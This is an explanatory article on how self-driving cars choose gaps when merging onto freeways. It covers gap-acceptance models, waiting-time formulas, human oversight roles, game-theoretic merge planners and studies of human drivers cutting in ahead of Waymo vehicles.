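# Human oversight of self-driving cars when they merge and choose gaps in traffic

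## Gaps, merges and the ways a human can oversee them

A vehicle merges when it leaves one stream of traffic, usually on an on-ramp, and takes a place in another that is already moving and has priority. Most drivers do this without much thought, while a self-driving system does it by calculation. Such a system is hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions, with no human watching the road. Engineers, companies and regulators disagree about whether a person should have a part in the decision to merge, and much of that disagreement depends on the times and distances involved.

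A car on a ramp might be travelling at 20 metres a second (45 mph) beside a freeway lane where traffic runs at 30 (67 mph). To merge between two cars in that lane, the driver, human or automated, must judge the distance to the car that will be in front (the lead gap) and to the car that will be behind (the rear gap). The rear car is closing at 10 metres a second, so a rear gap of 50 metres would disappear in five seconds if neither car changed speed. If the merging car accelerates at a steady 2 metres per second squared, it needs the same five seconds to match the traffic, and the rear car gains 25 metres on it. That leaves a rear gap of 25 metres, which is less than a second of travel at freeway speed. The manoeuvre also takes 125 metres of road, so the length of ramp still ahead matters as much as the gap. The driver behind may also ease off, hold speed or close up, and no instrument can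 measure that in advance.

The ramp limits how long a human has to oversee a merge. Drew (1965), in *Gap Acceptance Characteristics for Ramp-Freeway Surveillance and Control*, recorded more than 12,000 gaps at six on-ramps of the Gulf Freeway in Houston. Four of the ramps had acceleration lanes, where a joining car picks up speed, that were 250 to 370 feet long. A car at 50 mph covers that distance in about three and a half to five seconds. Newer ramps are often longer, but they still allow only seconds.

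### The critical gap

Gap acceptance is the decision to enter a space between two vehicles in another stream of traffic, or to wait for a later one. Engineers usually measure the gap in seconds, from when one vehicle passes a fixed point to when the next one does. The standard model gives each driver or system a critical gap, the shortest gap it will accept. A driver with a critical gap of four seconds accepts any gap of four seconds or more.

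Troutbeck and Brilon, in *Unsignalized Intersection Theory*, say that most traffic guides go further and assume that every driver has the same threshold and keeps to it every time. They call this assumption plainly unrealistic but still use it. Differences between drivers reduce the number of cars that can get in, while inconsistency within each driver increases it. These effects nearly cancel, so predictions are only a few per cent out. That is accurate enough for sizing a junction, but less useful for judging whether one particular merge was safe.

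Nobody can observe a critical gap directly. TU Delft's *Gap-acceptance theory and models*, a textbook chapter, gives an example from overtaking, where gaps are much longer than at a merge. A driver refuses gaps of 3, 9, 12 and 7 seconds and then accepts one of 19. An onlooker can conclude only that this driver's threshold lies between 12 and 19 seconds. Researchers therefore estimate the threshold statistically from many drivers. Drew defined it as the gap that drivers were as likely to accept as to refuse, and got values from 2.7 seconds at one Houston ramp to 4.7 at another. The critical gap seemed to depend on the ramp's layout but not on the volume of freeway traffic. The three longest critical gaps came from two ramps whose acceleration lanes ended abruptly at an overpass and one where the ramp climbed while the freeway descended.

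The critical gap also depends on what is approaching and how long the driver has waited. Sharma, Chakroborty and Chakraborty (2025), in *Modeling gap acceptance behavior allowing for perceptual distortions and exogenous influences*, filmed nearly 2,700 vehicles turning across traffic at two Indian intersections. Turning across traffic involves the same form of decision as merging. In Kanpur, the critical gap for drivers of four-wheeled vehicles was about 4.8 seconds in front of an approaching car or truck and 3.8 seconds in front of a motorbike or electric rickshaw. The gap also shrank as drivers waited, most sharply between those who had just arrived and those who had come to a stop. Sharma and colleagues explain this as drivers trading safety against urgency and accepting more risk when delayed.

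The model also distinguishes the actual gap from the gap the driver perceives. Psychologists have known for more than a century that people tend to overestimate short durations and underestimate long ones. If this holds in traffic, drivers think the tightest gaps are longer than they are, which is the more dangerous mistake. Speed is even harder to judge. TU Delft reports that drivers estimate distances fairly well but can hardly estimate the speed of an oncoming vehicle at all. That finding concerns overtaking drivers looking at a car some 500 metres away, and a car 50 metres back in the mirror is presumably easier to judge. Radar measures distance and closing speed directly, and impatience doesn't affect a computer's decisions unless someone programs it to behave that way. There is a strong case for leaving the decision to the machine on these parts of the task.

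### How long a car has to wait

A simple model shows what a cautious threshold costs. Suppose that cars pass at random at an average rate of q per second, each independently of the last. If the critical gap is T seconds, the probability that any given gap is long enough is

P = e^(−qT)

and the mean wait for such a gap is

W = (e^(qT) − qT − 1) / q

The second formula follows from the first. If each gap is long enough with probability P, a driver refuses on average 1/P − 1 = e^(qT) − 1 gaps before an acceptable one comes. Multiplying this number by the average length of a refused gap gives W.

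At 1,200 cars an hour, q is one car every three seconds. If T is 5 seconds, about 19 per cent of gaps are long enough. The driver refuses an average of 4.3 gaps, with a mean length of 1.8 seconds, and waits about 8 seconds on average. If T is 7 seconds, only about 10 per cent of gaps are long enough. The driver then refuses more than nine on average, and the mean wait is about 21 seconds, more than two and a half times as long. Raising T adds more to the wait in heavier traffic. At 1,800 cars an hour, the mean wait is about 17 seconds when T is 5 seconds and about 57 seconds when T is 7 seconds.

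Cowan (1984), in *Adams' formula revised*, traces the waiting formula to a 1936 paper by W. F. Adams on pedestrians waiting to cross a road. Cleveland and Capelle, in a chapter on queueing theory in traffic, give the same expression for a driver turning left across an oncoming stream. The formula's weakness is that it assumes cars arrive at random. Real drivers keep a couple of seconds behind the car in front and collect into bunches, so Troutbeck and Brilon call the random model deficient at high flows. Cowan rebuilt the formula for traffic that comes in bunches with openings between them. At a given flow, longer bunches can shorten the average wait because they leave longer openings. If bunch lengths vary widely, the wait goes back up, since a person who arrives beside a long bunch has to wait for it to pass. Cowan thought the new figures differed enough from Adams's to justify revising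 the practical rules for pedestrian crossings.

A more basic difference between a ramp and a kerb is that a pedestrian can wait at the kerb indefinitely, while a car must merge before the ramp ends. A mean wait of 8 seconds is longer than a moving car would have had beside the Houston freeway.

The merging car is also moving, which changes how many gaps it meets. At 1,200 cars an hour and 30 metres a second, freeway cars are on average 90 metres apart. One passes a stationary observer every three seconds, and one passes a car travelling alongside at 20 metres a second every nine seconds. If the merging car matches the speed of the traffic, none pass it. In practice, the merging driver chooses between the space alongside, the one ahead and the one behind, and reaches it by changing speed.

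The formula ignores how other drivers react. *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) instead treats a merge as a negotiation in which each driver influences the other. It draws on an experiment in which nine pairs of people drove two cars towards a single merge point in a linked simulator, seen from above. Every run began on a collision course. The drivers could only speed up or slow down, and could signal to each other only through the motion of their cars. They collided in 28 of 990 runs. The paper's model reproduced most of their behaviour. In it, each driver has a plan, forms a belief about the other's plan from the way the other car moves, and revises their own plan when the risk feels too high. The size of the gap depends on what both drivers do next, so there is no fixed gap to compare with a threshold. *Communication-Enabled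 Interactions in Highway Traffic* (Siebinga, 2024) adds that who went first depended mostly on the cars' initial positions and speeds and little on who was driving, which suggests that the order may be predictable. It also describes automated cars of the time as often over-cautious around human drivers, and sometimes awkward.

### Why waiting is not always the safe choice

Slowing down or stopping when in doubt works in most traffic situations, but it can make things worse on a ramp. While a merging car gets up to speed, the car behind gains on it by the square of the speed difference divided by twice the acceleration. For the car that started at 20 metres a second, that was 25 metres. A car that has stopped at the end of the ramp has to gain the full 30 metres a second, which takes 15 seconds at the same acceleration, and the car behind gains 225 metres. If the driver behind does nothing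 to help, the rear gap must be at least seven and a half seconds long just to avoid contact. By the waiting formula, a gap that long takes about 26 seconds to appear at 1,200 cars an hour, while other cars queue on the ramp.

Observations of real traffic show the same effect, though a smaller one. At one Houston ramp, Drew found a critical gap of 2.5 seconds for drivers who took the first gap they met and 3.1 seconds for those who had refused at least one. He called the second group "stopped" because he assumed that drivers who refused a gap had usually stopped, so the figure for cars actually at rest may be higher. He also noticed that drivers in heavy traffic avoided the acceleration lane, perhaps for fear of being trapped at its end while cars behind them took the gaps. Cleveland and Capelle likewise report that a car merging near freeway speed needs a considerably smaller gap than one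 that has had to stop. Drivers starting from low speed evidently accept gaps well under 7.5 seconds, and they presumably avoid collisions because someone on the freeway brakes.

This can be consistent with the Indian result, where waiting made drivers accept shorter gaps. A driver who has refused a gap on a ramp has lost speed needed for the merge, which can outweigh any growing impatience, while a driver turning at a junction has less speed to lose. The effect of impatience also varies. In a Canadian study of left turns that TU Delft summarises, accepted gaps grew over the first 30 seconds at the front of the queue and shrank only after that.

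Merging early also has drawbacks. Tang and Hu (2025) analyze the trade-off for a self-driving car in *Analytical Formulation of Autonomous Vehicle Freeway Merging Control with State-Dependent Discharge Rates*. A car that merges at the start of the acceleration lane is still much slower than the freeway traffic, which raises the risk of sudden braking and a crash and sends a wave of slowing traffic back along the freeway. Merging later and faster disturbs the traffic less but leaves less road in which to find another gap. Their method weighs delay against crash risk to choose where and how fast to merge. This is one of many ways planning software can handle the problem.

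They also calculate the total gap a merge requires by adding the following driver's response time, the time the freeway car needs to brake to a halt, and the time the merging car needs to do the same. With a response time of one second, hard braking at 8 metres per second squared, and speeds of 30 and 25 metres per second, the required gap is 7.9 seconds. The Houston drivers accepted gaps of 2.7 to 4.7 seconds. In random traffic of 1,200 cars an hour, a gap of at least 7.9 seconds is available about 7 per cent of the time, and the mean wait is half a minute. A car that waited for one would often reach the end of the ramp first. So even with better sensing, a designer who wants a safe merge has to decide how far to rely on other drivers to make room.

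### Where a human can come in

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels. The levels describe how the human and the system divide the driving tasks while the system is on. They don't measure how well the system performs its tasks.

| Level | What the system does | The human's part in a merge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or brakes briefly in an emergency | All of it |
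| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | Chooses the gap and does the rest |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches and remains responsible, even if the system picks the gap |
| 3 | Drives within set conditions | Need not watch, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Drives within set conditions and deals with its own failures | None required |
| 5 | As Level 4, wherever a human could drive | None required |

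Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. At Level 3, the system takes over the job of watching the road, and at Level 4, nobody in the car needs to be ready to help. A Level 4 system that cannot continue must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state, such as parked on the shoulder. This is a sensible last resort on most roads, but at a merge it can leave the car stopped at the end of a ramp.

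Two terms describe whether a human has a say in a particular decision, which the levels do not specify. A human is "in the loop" when the system needs their input before it carries out a decision, and "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while they watch and can step in.

Suppose the car from the opening example had to ask for approval before merging, and the answer took four seconds. If it held its speed while it waited, it would use up 80 metres of ramp, and the rear gap would shrink from 50 metres to 10, so the gap the person approved would no longer exist. If it accelerated instead, a refusal would find it going faster with less ramp left. With the human on the loop, the merge goes ahead on time, but the person has only the few seconds of the merge to notice a mistake, decide on a response and carry it out. A late correction, such as braking halfway into the lane, may be more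 dangerous than the original error.

A person can fill one of these roles from the driving seat, either as an ordinary motorist using driver assistance or as a safety driver, a trained employee who watches a self-driving system under test. The motorist is usually on the loop, although some systems propose a lane change and wait for the driver to confirm it. Either person can perform a takeover, in which control passes from the system to the human. They can see the traffic directly and in the mirrors, and feel the road, with no transmission delay. However, after an hour of uneventful motorway driving, they may not be paying attention to the traffic.

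In remote driving, a person elsewhere directly controls the steering, brakes and accelerator over a data link. The remote driver merges much as any driver would, but works from camera images and with latency, the delay before an event at the vehicle appears on the remote screen or before a command reaches the vehicle. At 30 metres a second, a car travels 15 metres during half a second of latency.

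In remote assistance, unlike remote driving, the remote person only gives advice, for example that a lane is closed or that the car may go round a parked truck, while the vehicle's own system steers and brakes. If the car stays still until the advice comes, the person is in the loop for that decision. This suits a confusing scene in which a stationary car can wait. It does little for a gap that will close in five seconds, so an assistant can usefully help with a merge only before the car enters the ramp or after it has stopped. Companies and critics sometimes call both arrangements "remote operation", which obscures who is driving.

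Finally, people who take no part in a merge can still help decide how it goes. Engineers choose the critical gap and how much yielding to expect from the car behind. Companies choose which ramps to use, and in what weather. Regulators can keep driverless cars off freeways or write the required distance into law, as a United Nations regulation does with a formula for safe lane changes. They all have weeks to discuss evidence that a driver would have to weigh in seconds. But their mistakes also affect more merges than a single driver's would. If engineers set T at 5 seconds when 7 was right, the fleet will repeat the error at every ramp until somebody changes the number.

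## How a self-driving car chooses a gap, and how other drivers respond

A fixed critical gap doesn't account for how the driver behind will react, so software that plans merges often includes a model of that driver. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe a simple planner of this type in *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving*. The planner starts to move towards a gap, checks how the driver behind the gap reacts, and uses the reaction to decide whether to continue. The researchers have tested it only in simulation, with computer programs as the other drivers.

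### The merge as a game

The car merges from a ramp into a single lane of traffic. The planner uses each main-road car's speed, distance from the merge point and turn signals. It gets no radio messages from other cars, so it has to infer what their drivers intend. It lists the vehicles in the order in which they entered the area and considers one main-road driver at a time, because considering them all together would soon require too much computation. Liu and colleagues also assume that main-road drivers stay in their lane and respond only by changing speed. They acknowledge that this is a limitation on roads with several lanes, where a driver may move over.

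Facing one driver, the self-driving car can merge ahead or yield, and the driver can yield or accelerate. The choices fit together if one party goes first and the other gives way. They clash if both go, which risks a collision, or if both hang back, which wastes the gap. The planner works out a cost to each party for each outcome:

C = ω·t + (1 − ω)·a² + s·|a + a′|

Here t is the time the party takes to reach the merge point, a is the steady acceleration it needs to arrive in that time, and a′ is the other party's acceleration. The value of s is 1 if the choices clash and 0 if they fit. The weight ω, between 0 and 1, represents driving style. The higher it is, the more the driver cares about time relative to a smooth ride. Liu and colleagues call C a payoff, but a driver wants less of everything in it, so the best choice is the one with the lowest C.

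The arrival time depends on who goes first. If the other car is d′ metres from the merge point at speed v′, then

t = d′/v′ − h to go first

t = d′/v′ + h to yield

where h is the safe following interval on the main road, in seconds. (One of the printed formulas has these signs the other way round, but the explanation beside it requires this order.) A car at distance d and speed v then needs the acceleration

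a = 2(d − v·t) / t²

Suppose both cars are 100 metres from the merge point at 10 metres a second, so that each would arrive in 10 seconds, and h is 2 seconds. To go first, either car must arrive in 8 seconds, which takes an acceleration of about 0.63 metres per second squared. To yield, it must arrive in 12 seconds, which takes gentle braking at about 0.28. If the self-driving car is merging, the main-road driver's costs are

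yield: 12ω + 0.08(1 − ω)

accelerate: 8ω + 0.39(1 − ω) + 1.25

The 1.25 is the penalty for a clash. The two costs are equal when ω is about 0.36. The model predicts that a driver with a higher ω will accelerate to keep the merging car out, and a driver with a lower ω will let it in.

The planner still has to work out where the two sets of preferences lead. Many earlier planners looked for a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither party can do better by changing its choice alone, and assumed that both parties were perfectly rational. Liu and colleagues wanted to allow for drivers who adjust step by step, so they used evolutionary game theory, in which a strategy spreads when it does better than average. Let x be the probability that the self-driving car yields and y the probability that the driver does. Then

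rate of change of x = x(1 − x)(Y − G)

where Y is the car's average payoff from yielding, given the current y, and G is its average payoff from going first. The equation for y has the same form. The planner looks for a pair of values at which a small departure dies away, which is known as an evolutionarily stable strategy. If the car merges and the driver yields at that point (x = 0, y = 1), the car goes ahead. If it is the other way round, the car drops back and considers the next driver.

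The change of method matters less than it might seem. In a game with two parties and two choices each, an outcome passes the evolutionary test only if each party would lose by switching alone, so it is also a Nash equilibrium. The evolutionary version also describes how the parties might reach that outcome.

In the example, the outcome depends on both weights, because 0.36 is also the threshold above which the self-driving car would press on against an accelerating driver. If one party's ω is above 0.36 and the other's is below, the more impatient party goes first. If both are below, either order is stable and the starting probabilities determine which one results. If both are above, the only stable outcome is that both press on. As printed, the formulas can therefore produce a collision course, because they weigh the penalty for a clash against the time saved. Collision avoidance elsewhere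 in the software would presumably intervene, but the engineers who choose the car's ω are still making a decision about safety.

### Estimating a driver's style

The planner cannot observe a driver's ω, so it estimates the value by comparing its predictions with whether the driver's car speeds up. It starts with a range from 0 to 1 and uses the midpoint, 0.5, as its first estimate. If it predicts that the driver will accelerate and the driver doesn't, it lowers the upper limit to the value at which its prediction would have changed. If it predicts that the driver will yield and the driver accelerates, it raises the lower limit in the same way. The midpoint of the new range becomes the next estimate.

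In the example, the first estimate of 0.5 is above 0.36, so the model predicts that the driver will resist a merge. The self-driving car speeds up as if to go first. If the driver doesn't accelerate in response, the upper limit falls to 0.36 and the estimate to 0.18, and the model now predicts that the driver will give way. If the driver does accelerate, the prediction was right and the estimate stays at 0.5.

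The method depends on interpreting each reaction correctly. A driver may slow down because the car in front has braked, and the planner would classify that as courtesy. The published algorithm has no step that widens the range again after a mistake. It also assumes that each driver has one fixed style, but a real driver may let one car in and refuse the next.

The driver behind must also notice that the self-driving car is testing them. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, the car tests drivers by accelerating along the ramp. A simulated driver can react to that, but a human may not realise that it means anything. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic*, studied recordings of real merges and classed the drivers behind as courteous if they made room and rude if they competed for the space. They timed each merge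 from the moment the merging car's front wheel crossed the lane line, because the driver behind usually can't tell what the merging driver intends before then.

Testing also uses up road. The planner makes a decision once a second, and the simulated driver who closed the gap took half a second to respond, so a single test takes about a second, or 22 metres at 50 mph. A car that began testing only when it reached one of the short acceleration lanes Drew studied in Houston would have time for three to five tests before the lane ended.

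### What happened in simulation

Liu and colleagues put five cars on the main road, all travelling at 10 metres a second (22 mph), the speed of congested traffic. Each car followed a standard formula that sets acceleration from the car's own speed and its distance from the car in front. They gave aggressive drivers a preferred following interval of about 1 second and cautious drivers one of about 2 seconds.

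In one scenario, the driver of the third car was aggressive. About two seconds into the run, the self-driving car accelerated towards the gap ahead of the third car. Half a second later, the third car sped up and closed the gap. The planner revised its estimate of the driver, and the self-driving car instead merged ahead of the next car back, whose driver was cautious.

A fixed rule with a critical gap of 3 seconds would have chosen the wrong gap. It would have accepted the space ahead of the aggressive driver, which started at 36 metres, or 3.6 seconds at that speed, but was about to close. It would have refused the space ahead of the cautious driver, where the merge worked, because that space started at only 26 metres, or 2.6 seconds.

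When the third driver was cautious instead, with the same starting positions, the self-driving car merged ahead of that driver. In another scenario, all five drivers were aggressive, and the car kept slowing down until it merged. Slowing down does little harm when traffic is moving at 22 mph, but on a free-flowing freeway it could leave the car almost stationary at the end of the ramp, where it would need a gap of seven seconds or more. Liu and colleagues don't report a run in which the car reached the end of the ramp before merging.

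They also ran the first scenario 100 times with their own planner and with three others based on game theory.

| Planner | Collisions in 100 tests | Mean jerk (m/s³) | Mean time to collision (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0 | 0.31 | 4.51 |
| Stackelberg (leader and follower) | 1 | 0.31 | 5.85 |
| Potential game | 6 | 0.42 | 5.45 |
| Evolutionary game (Liu and colleagues) | 0 | 0.25 | 6.22 |

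Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and passengers feel it as roughness. Time to collision is how long two cars would take to touch if both held their speed. The new planner did best or joint best on all three measures, so it disturbed the simulated traffic least. It had no collisions in 100 tests, but that result is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3 per cent, which would be far too high on a real ramp, and the Nash planner had no collisions either. Liu and colleagues also report that one main-road car, MV5, ended at a higher speed with their planner, which they take as a sign of better traffic flow. But their table of starting distances puts MV5 at the front of the line, where a merge behind it should make little difference, so it is unclear what its final speed measures.

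The paper's title refers to social acceptance, which the study infers from smoothness, speed and safety without asking any drivers what they thought. The simulated drivers also suited the planner, since each had a single fixed style, as the planner assumes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bench4Merge* that most simulators have this weakness. Cars that follow a rule, they argue, lack the variety and randomness of real traffic, so they are a poor test of a planner meant for close interaction. Their own test bases the behaviour of surrounding cars on large sets of recorded driving, which should make it harder to pass, though it is still a simulation.

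### Other ways to choose a gap

The simplest alternative is to write fixed rules, as developers did for early self-driving cars. In *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, a survey of planning methods, Lin and Tian (2025) say that such rules are easy to interpret and that engineers can build traffic law into them directly. But the rules are rigid, and human drivers don't keep to a fixed rule in heavy traffic. Wang and colleagues, who used recordings of real merges, report that drivers start to merge even when the gap is below the critical value, relying on the driver behind to enlarge it.

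A Stackelberg game gives one party the role of leader. The self-driving car chooses the action u that maximises

R(u, b(u))

where R is the car's reward and b(u) is the other driver's best reply to u. This represents something that a fixed rule leaves out, since the car's own move changes what the other driver does. It is also slow to compute, because the planner has to work out the driver's best reply to every action it considers. Liu and colleagues object that on a real road it is often unclear who is leading. If a driver who is supposed to follow also expects to lead, both cars go.

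A Bayesian game treats the driver's type as unknown and keeps a probability for each possibility. Suppose the planner starts with an even chance that a driver is aggressive, and that aggressive drivers speed up in response to a merging car 80 per cent of the time and cautious ones 20 per cent. If the driver speeds up once, the probability that they are aggressive rises to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

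After a second burst of speed, the probability rises to about 0.94. If the driver then slows down, it returns to 0.8. A single misleading reaction has a less lasting effect here than in Liu and colleagues' method, where it permanently rules out part of the range. But somebody has to supply the 80 and 20 per cent figures for this method.

Other planners search through possible futures. In *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic*, Isele (2019) builds a tree of moves and replies, as a chess program does, to merge into gaps shorter than the car, which a fixed gap rule would never accept. *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction* (2023) combines a similar search with a learned model that assigns probabilities to what surrounding traffic will do. Computing time also limits this approach, since each extra car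 and each extra second the planner looks ahead multiplies the number of branches.

Learned policies avoid most of that calculation at the moment of merging. In reinforcement learning, a program makes many thousands of simulated merges and learns to favour the actions that earned the most reward. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2019) applies the method to ramps with no open gap, where the car has to find out which drivers are willing to slow down. The resulting policy can respond to patterns that nobody wrote rules for, but it may fail when real drivers behave differently from those in training. It is also difficult to inspect. An engineer can find the line in Liu and colleagues' planner that made it yield, but cannot do the same with a trained network. These are serious drawbacks for a company that must explain a crash or a regulator that must approve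 a system beforehand.

### The freezing robot problem

All these methods except the fixed rule try to predict how others will respond, partly to avoid a failure that researchers first analysed in robots moving among pedestrians. Trautman (2013) calls this the freezing robot problem in the doctoral thesis *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*. A robot predicts where each person might walk and avoids all those places. Its predictions become less certain the further ahead it looks, so the area to avoid around each person grows. In a crowd, these areas soon cover the whole floor. The robot finds no safe path, so it either stops or makes a large and sometimes dangerous detour.

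The same thing happens to a cautious planner on a ramp. In the earlier example of a car joining a freeway at 20 metres a second, 25 metres of the rear gap remained as long as the car behind held its speed. If that car also accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it covers another 25 metres in the same five seconds and none of the rear gap remains. A planner that allows for this possibility must refuse the gap. If it also allows for hard braking by the car in front, it must refuse much longer gaps, and in dense traffic it will find none it can accept. Yet human drivers merge in such traffic every day, because the driver behind hardly ever does the worst thing possible.

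Trautman argues that better prediction isn't enough for a robot moving among people. Suppose the robot knew exactly where each person would walk if it weren't there. If two people came towards it shoulder to shoulder, it would see no room between them and go round, even if they would have moved apart to let it through. During one run in a university cafeteria, the robot hit a wall while trying to keep out of people's way. It lacked a model of how people adjust to one another. *Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) likewise argues that even a perfect forecast of the traffic doesn't help a car merge if the only way in is to get another driver to make room.

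Trautman tested the idea in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology, in 488 runs among people getting their lunch. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner that allowed for it. According to *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), the journal version of the work, the best planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control, in crowds of nearly 0.8 people per square metre. This real-world evidence strongly supports modelling cooperation, but it comes from a slow robot among pedestrians, who can stop within a step.

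A planner gets stuck on the ramp if it wrongly assumes that other drivers won't make room, but wrongly expecting them to cooperate may cause a crash. *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* (2021) attributes the difficulty to drivers' intentions, since a driver who sees the merging car may choose to proceed or yield, and the planner has to respond to that choice. Liu and colleagues' tests are a reasonable compromise because the car can still back out of a brief acceleration, although it loses that option as the ramp runs out.

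### Drivers who cut in ahead of a Waymo

The planners described so far predict how people respond to any merging car, but people may respond differently when they can see that the car drives itself. If they expect it to give way every time, they can take space from it at no risk. In the worked example above, a main-road driver who is sure that the self-driving car will yield does better by accelerating, whatever their ω. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou trace the general argument to Millard-Ball, who made it about pedestrians in 2018.

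In the preprint *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) compared how closely human drivers cut in ahead of Waymo's self-driving cars and ahead of human-driven cars on real roads. They used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which holds short recordings of traffic made by Waymo's cars. From 25,906 recordings on highways and other main roads, each about nine seconds long, they extracted 706 cases in which a human driver cut in ahead of the Waymo and 3,172 in which one cut in ahead of another human-driven car. The median distance from the back of the car cutting in to the front of the car behind it was 7.58 metres when the car behind was a Waymo and 9.57 metres when it was human-driven.

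With samples of this size, the difference of about two metres is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread within the groups, is 0.22 in size, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. If one picked a cut-in at random from each group, the one ahead of the Waymo would have the shorter gap about 57 times in 100. Cut-ins ahead of a Waymo more often left less than 10 metres (68 per cent, compared with 52 per cent ahead of human-driven cars), but they less often left less than 5 metres (9 per cent, compared with 14 per cent).

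Drivers who cut in ahead of a Waymo were travelling at a median of 51.7 kilometres an hour, compared with 37.7 for those who cut in ahead of a human-driven car. Higher speed normally calls for a longer gap, so speed alone would have made the gaps ahead of Waymos longer. But the difference in speed suggests that the Waymo group included more highway driving, and other conditions may have differed too. Alhuraish and colleagues repeated the comparison of gaps for cases in which the car behind was travelling at between 40 and 65 kilometres an hour. The median gap was 7.51 metres for the 291 cut-ins ahead of Waymos and 9.25 metres for the 1,007 ahead of other cars. The difference was almost as large as before, so speed doesn't fully explain it.

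The way a Waymo drives may account for part of the rest. Alhuraish and colleagues point out that it keeps a longer distance from the car ahead, which gives other drivers more places to cut in. A driver changing lanes may take the space without knowing or caring what is driving the car behind. The researchers also suggest that some drivers may deliberately exploit a car they expect to yield, while others may simply feel safe in front of one that brakes smoothly and reliably. The recordings can't separate these explanations because they show how cars moved, not what drivers intended.

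Alhuraish and colleagues describe the higher speed of drivers who cut in ahead of Waymos as a higher closing speed, and take it as support for exploitation. This seems to be a mistake. In 91 per cent of these cases, the car cutting in was going at least as fast as the Waymo, and a faster car in front is pulling away. A growing gap of 7.58 metres may be safer than a shrinking gap of 9.57 metres. The preprint also defines minimum distance as the smallest separation during the whole lane change, yet reports a median of 12.10 metres for Waymos, which is more than the median gap at entry. That can't be right under its definitions, so another team needs to confirm the two-metre difference.

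Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that self-driving cars on highways add at least two metres to the safety margin they keep when cars in the next lane might cut in. The extra distance would give the self-driving car more time to react, but if drivers cut in partly because following distances are long, it would also lead more of them to do so.

### What simulator studies found

In a simulator, researchers can keep the traffic the same and change only what people believe about the other car. *An investigation into human-autonomous vs. human-human vehicle interaction in time-critical situations* (Trende, Unni and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment of this kind with 17 people at simulated junctions. Each driver waited at a stop sign beside traffic moving at 50 kilometres an hour. The only usable gap was so tight that the car behind it would have to brake if the driver pulled out. That car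 was presented as automated at half the junctions and as human-driven at the other half, but the program moved it in the same way at both.

When participants could earn money by finishing within a time limit, they took the gap in front of an automated car 89.0 per cent of the time and the gap in front of a human driver 69.4 per cent of the time. Without the time limit, they did so 27.1 and 34.1 per cent of the time, so they were, if anything, slightly more careful around the automated car. The results agree with the road data only for drivers in a hurry. The difference under time pressure was statistically significant, but the calculation used 168 decisions by only 17 people, and one person's decisions tend to be similar. Trende and colleagues had also told participants that the automated cars were programmed to drive defensively and avoid collisions.

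*In the driver's mind* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2024) found no such effect. At Delft University of Technology, 30 people drove behind a slow car on a simulated two-lane road and decided whether to overtake before an oncoming car arrived. Software always controlled the oncoming car, but in one of two sessions participants believed that the experimenter was driving it, because he sat beside them and pretended to operate a second simulator. In the other session, they believed it was automated. Across 3,438 decisions, participants were about equally willing to overtake in both sessions (p = 0.29).

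The study was precise enough to rule out a large average effect. Its estimate and margin of error put the increase in the odds that a driver accepted a gap with the automated car at no more than about 12 per cent. In Trende and colleagues' timed trials, the odds were more than three times as high with the automated car. But Mohammad and colleagues also report substantial differences between individuals, so a few drivers may have taken advantage of the automated car while others avoided it.

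The most likely reason for the disagreement is what participants had been told beforehand. Mohammad and colleagues note that Trende's team and one other told people how automated cars would behave, and both found that drivers accepted smaller gaps. Studies that gave no such information found no difference. The tasks also carried different risks. An error at a junction might mean that another car has to brake, while an error in overtaking could mean a head-on collision, and few people would risk that by relying on the other car to give way. Incentives may also have mattered, since participants in the Delft study were not hurrying to earn a bonus.

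If expectations are what matter, drivers' behaviour on real roads will depend on what they have learned about these cars. The dataset behind the cut-in study dates from 2021 or earlier, when far fewer people had driven near a Waymo. Drivers who now meet these cars every day have gained the equivalent of Trende's briefing through experience. The effect may have grown since then, but none of these studies measured whether it has.

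Mohammad and colleagues also tested whether an oncoming car could influence drivers by slowing briefly to suggest that it was leaving room. In some trials it braked for two seconds and then returned to its original speed. Neither gentle nor hard braking changed what people did. The oncoming car was 240 or 280 metres away when it appeared, and people judge the speed of oncoming cars poorly, so many may not have noticed the braking. A car in the next lane at a merge is much closer, but drivers may still miss a speed change that a planner uses as a signal, even if the change is obvious in the software.

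### Why the decision is hard to specify in advance

Ideally, a specification for safe merging would state which gaps a car may enter. A rule about distance and speed is easy to state and check, but whether a gap is safe also depends on the driver behind, who responds only once the car starts to merge. In Liu and colleagues' first scenario, the larger gap was the wrong one, and the planner could learn this only by trying to enter it.

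Engineers can specify how the car chooses a gap instead of specifying the gap itself. They then have to justify less visible choices: how much weight to give time, how heavily to penalize a clash, and what types of driver to simulate. Each choice affects which merges the car attempts, and none has an agreed correct answer. Most of the evidence for such planners comes from simulated traffic. There is little evidence from real roads on how people treat self-driving cars, and it can be interpreted in more than one way.

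The right values may also change once the cars are common. If a company programs its cars to yield whenever a driver resists, drivers may learn to resist more often, and the engineers' estimate of the share of courteous drivers will be out of date. Making the cars more assertive may discourage resistance, but it may also cause more collisions with people who haven't yet learned to expect assertive cars. Alhuraish and colleagues ask whether self-driving cars should be a little unpredictable for this reason, though that would make them harder to test and certify.

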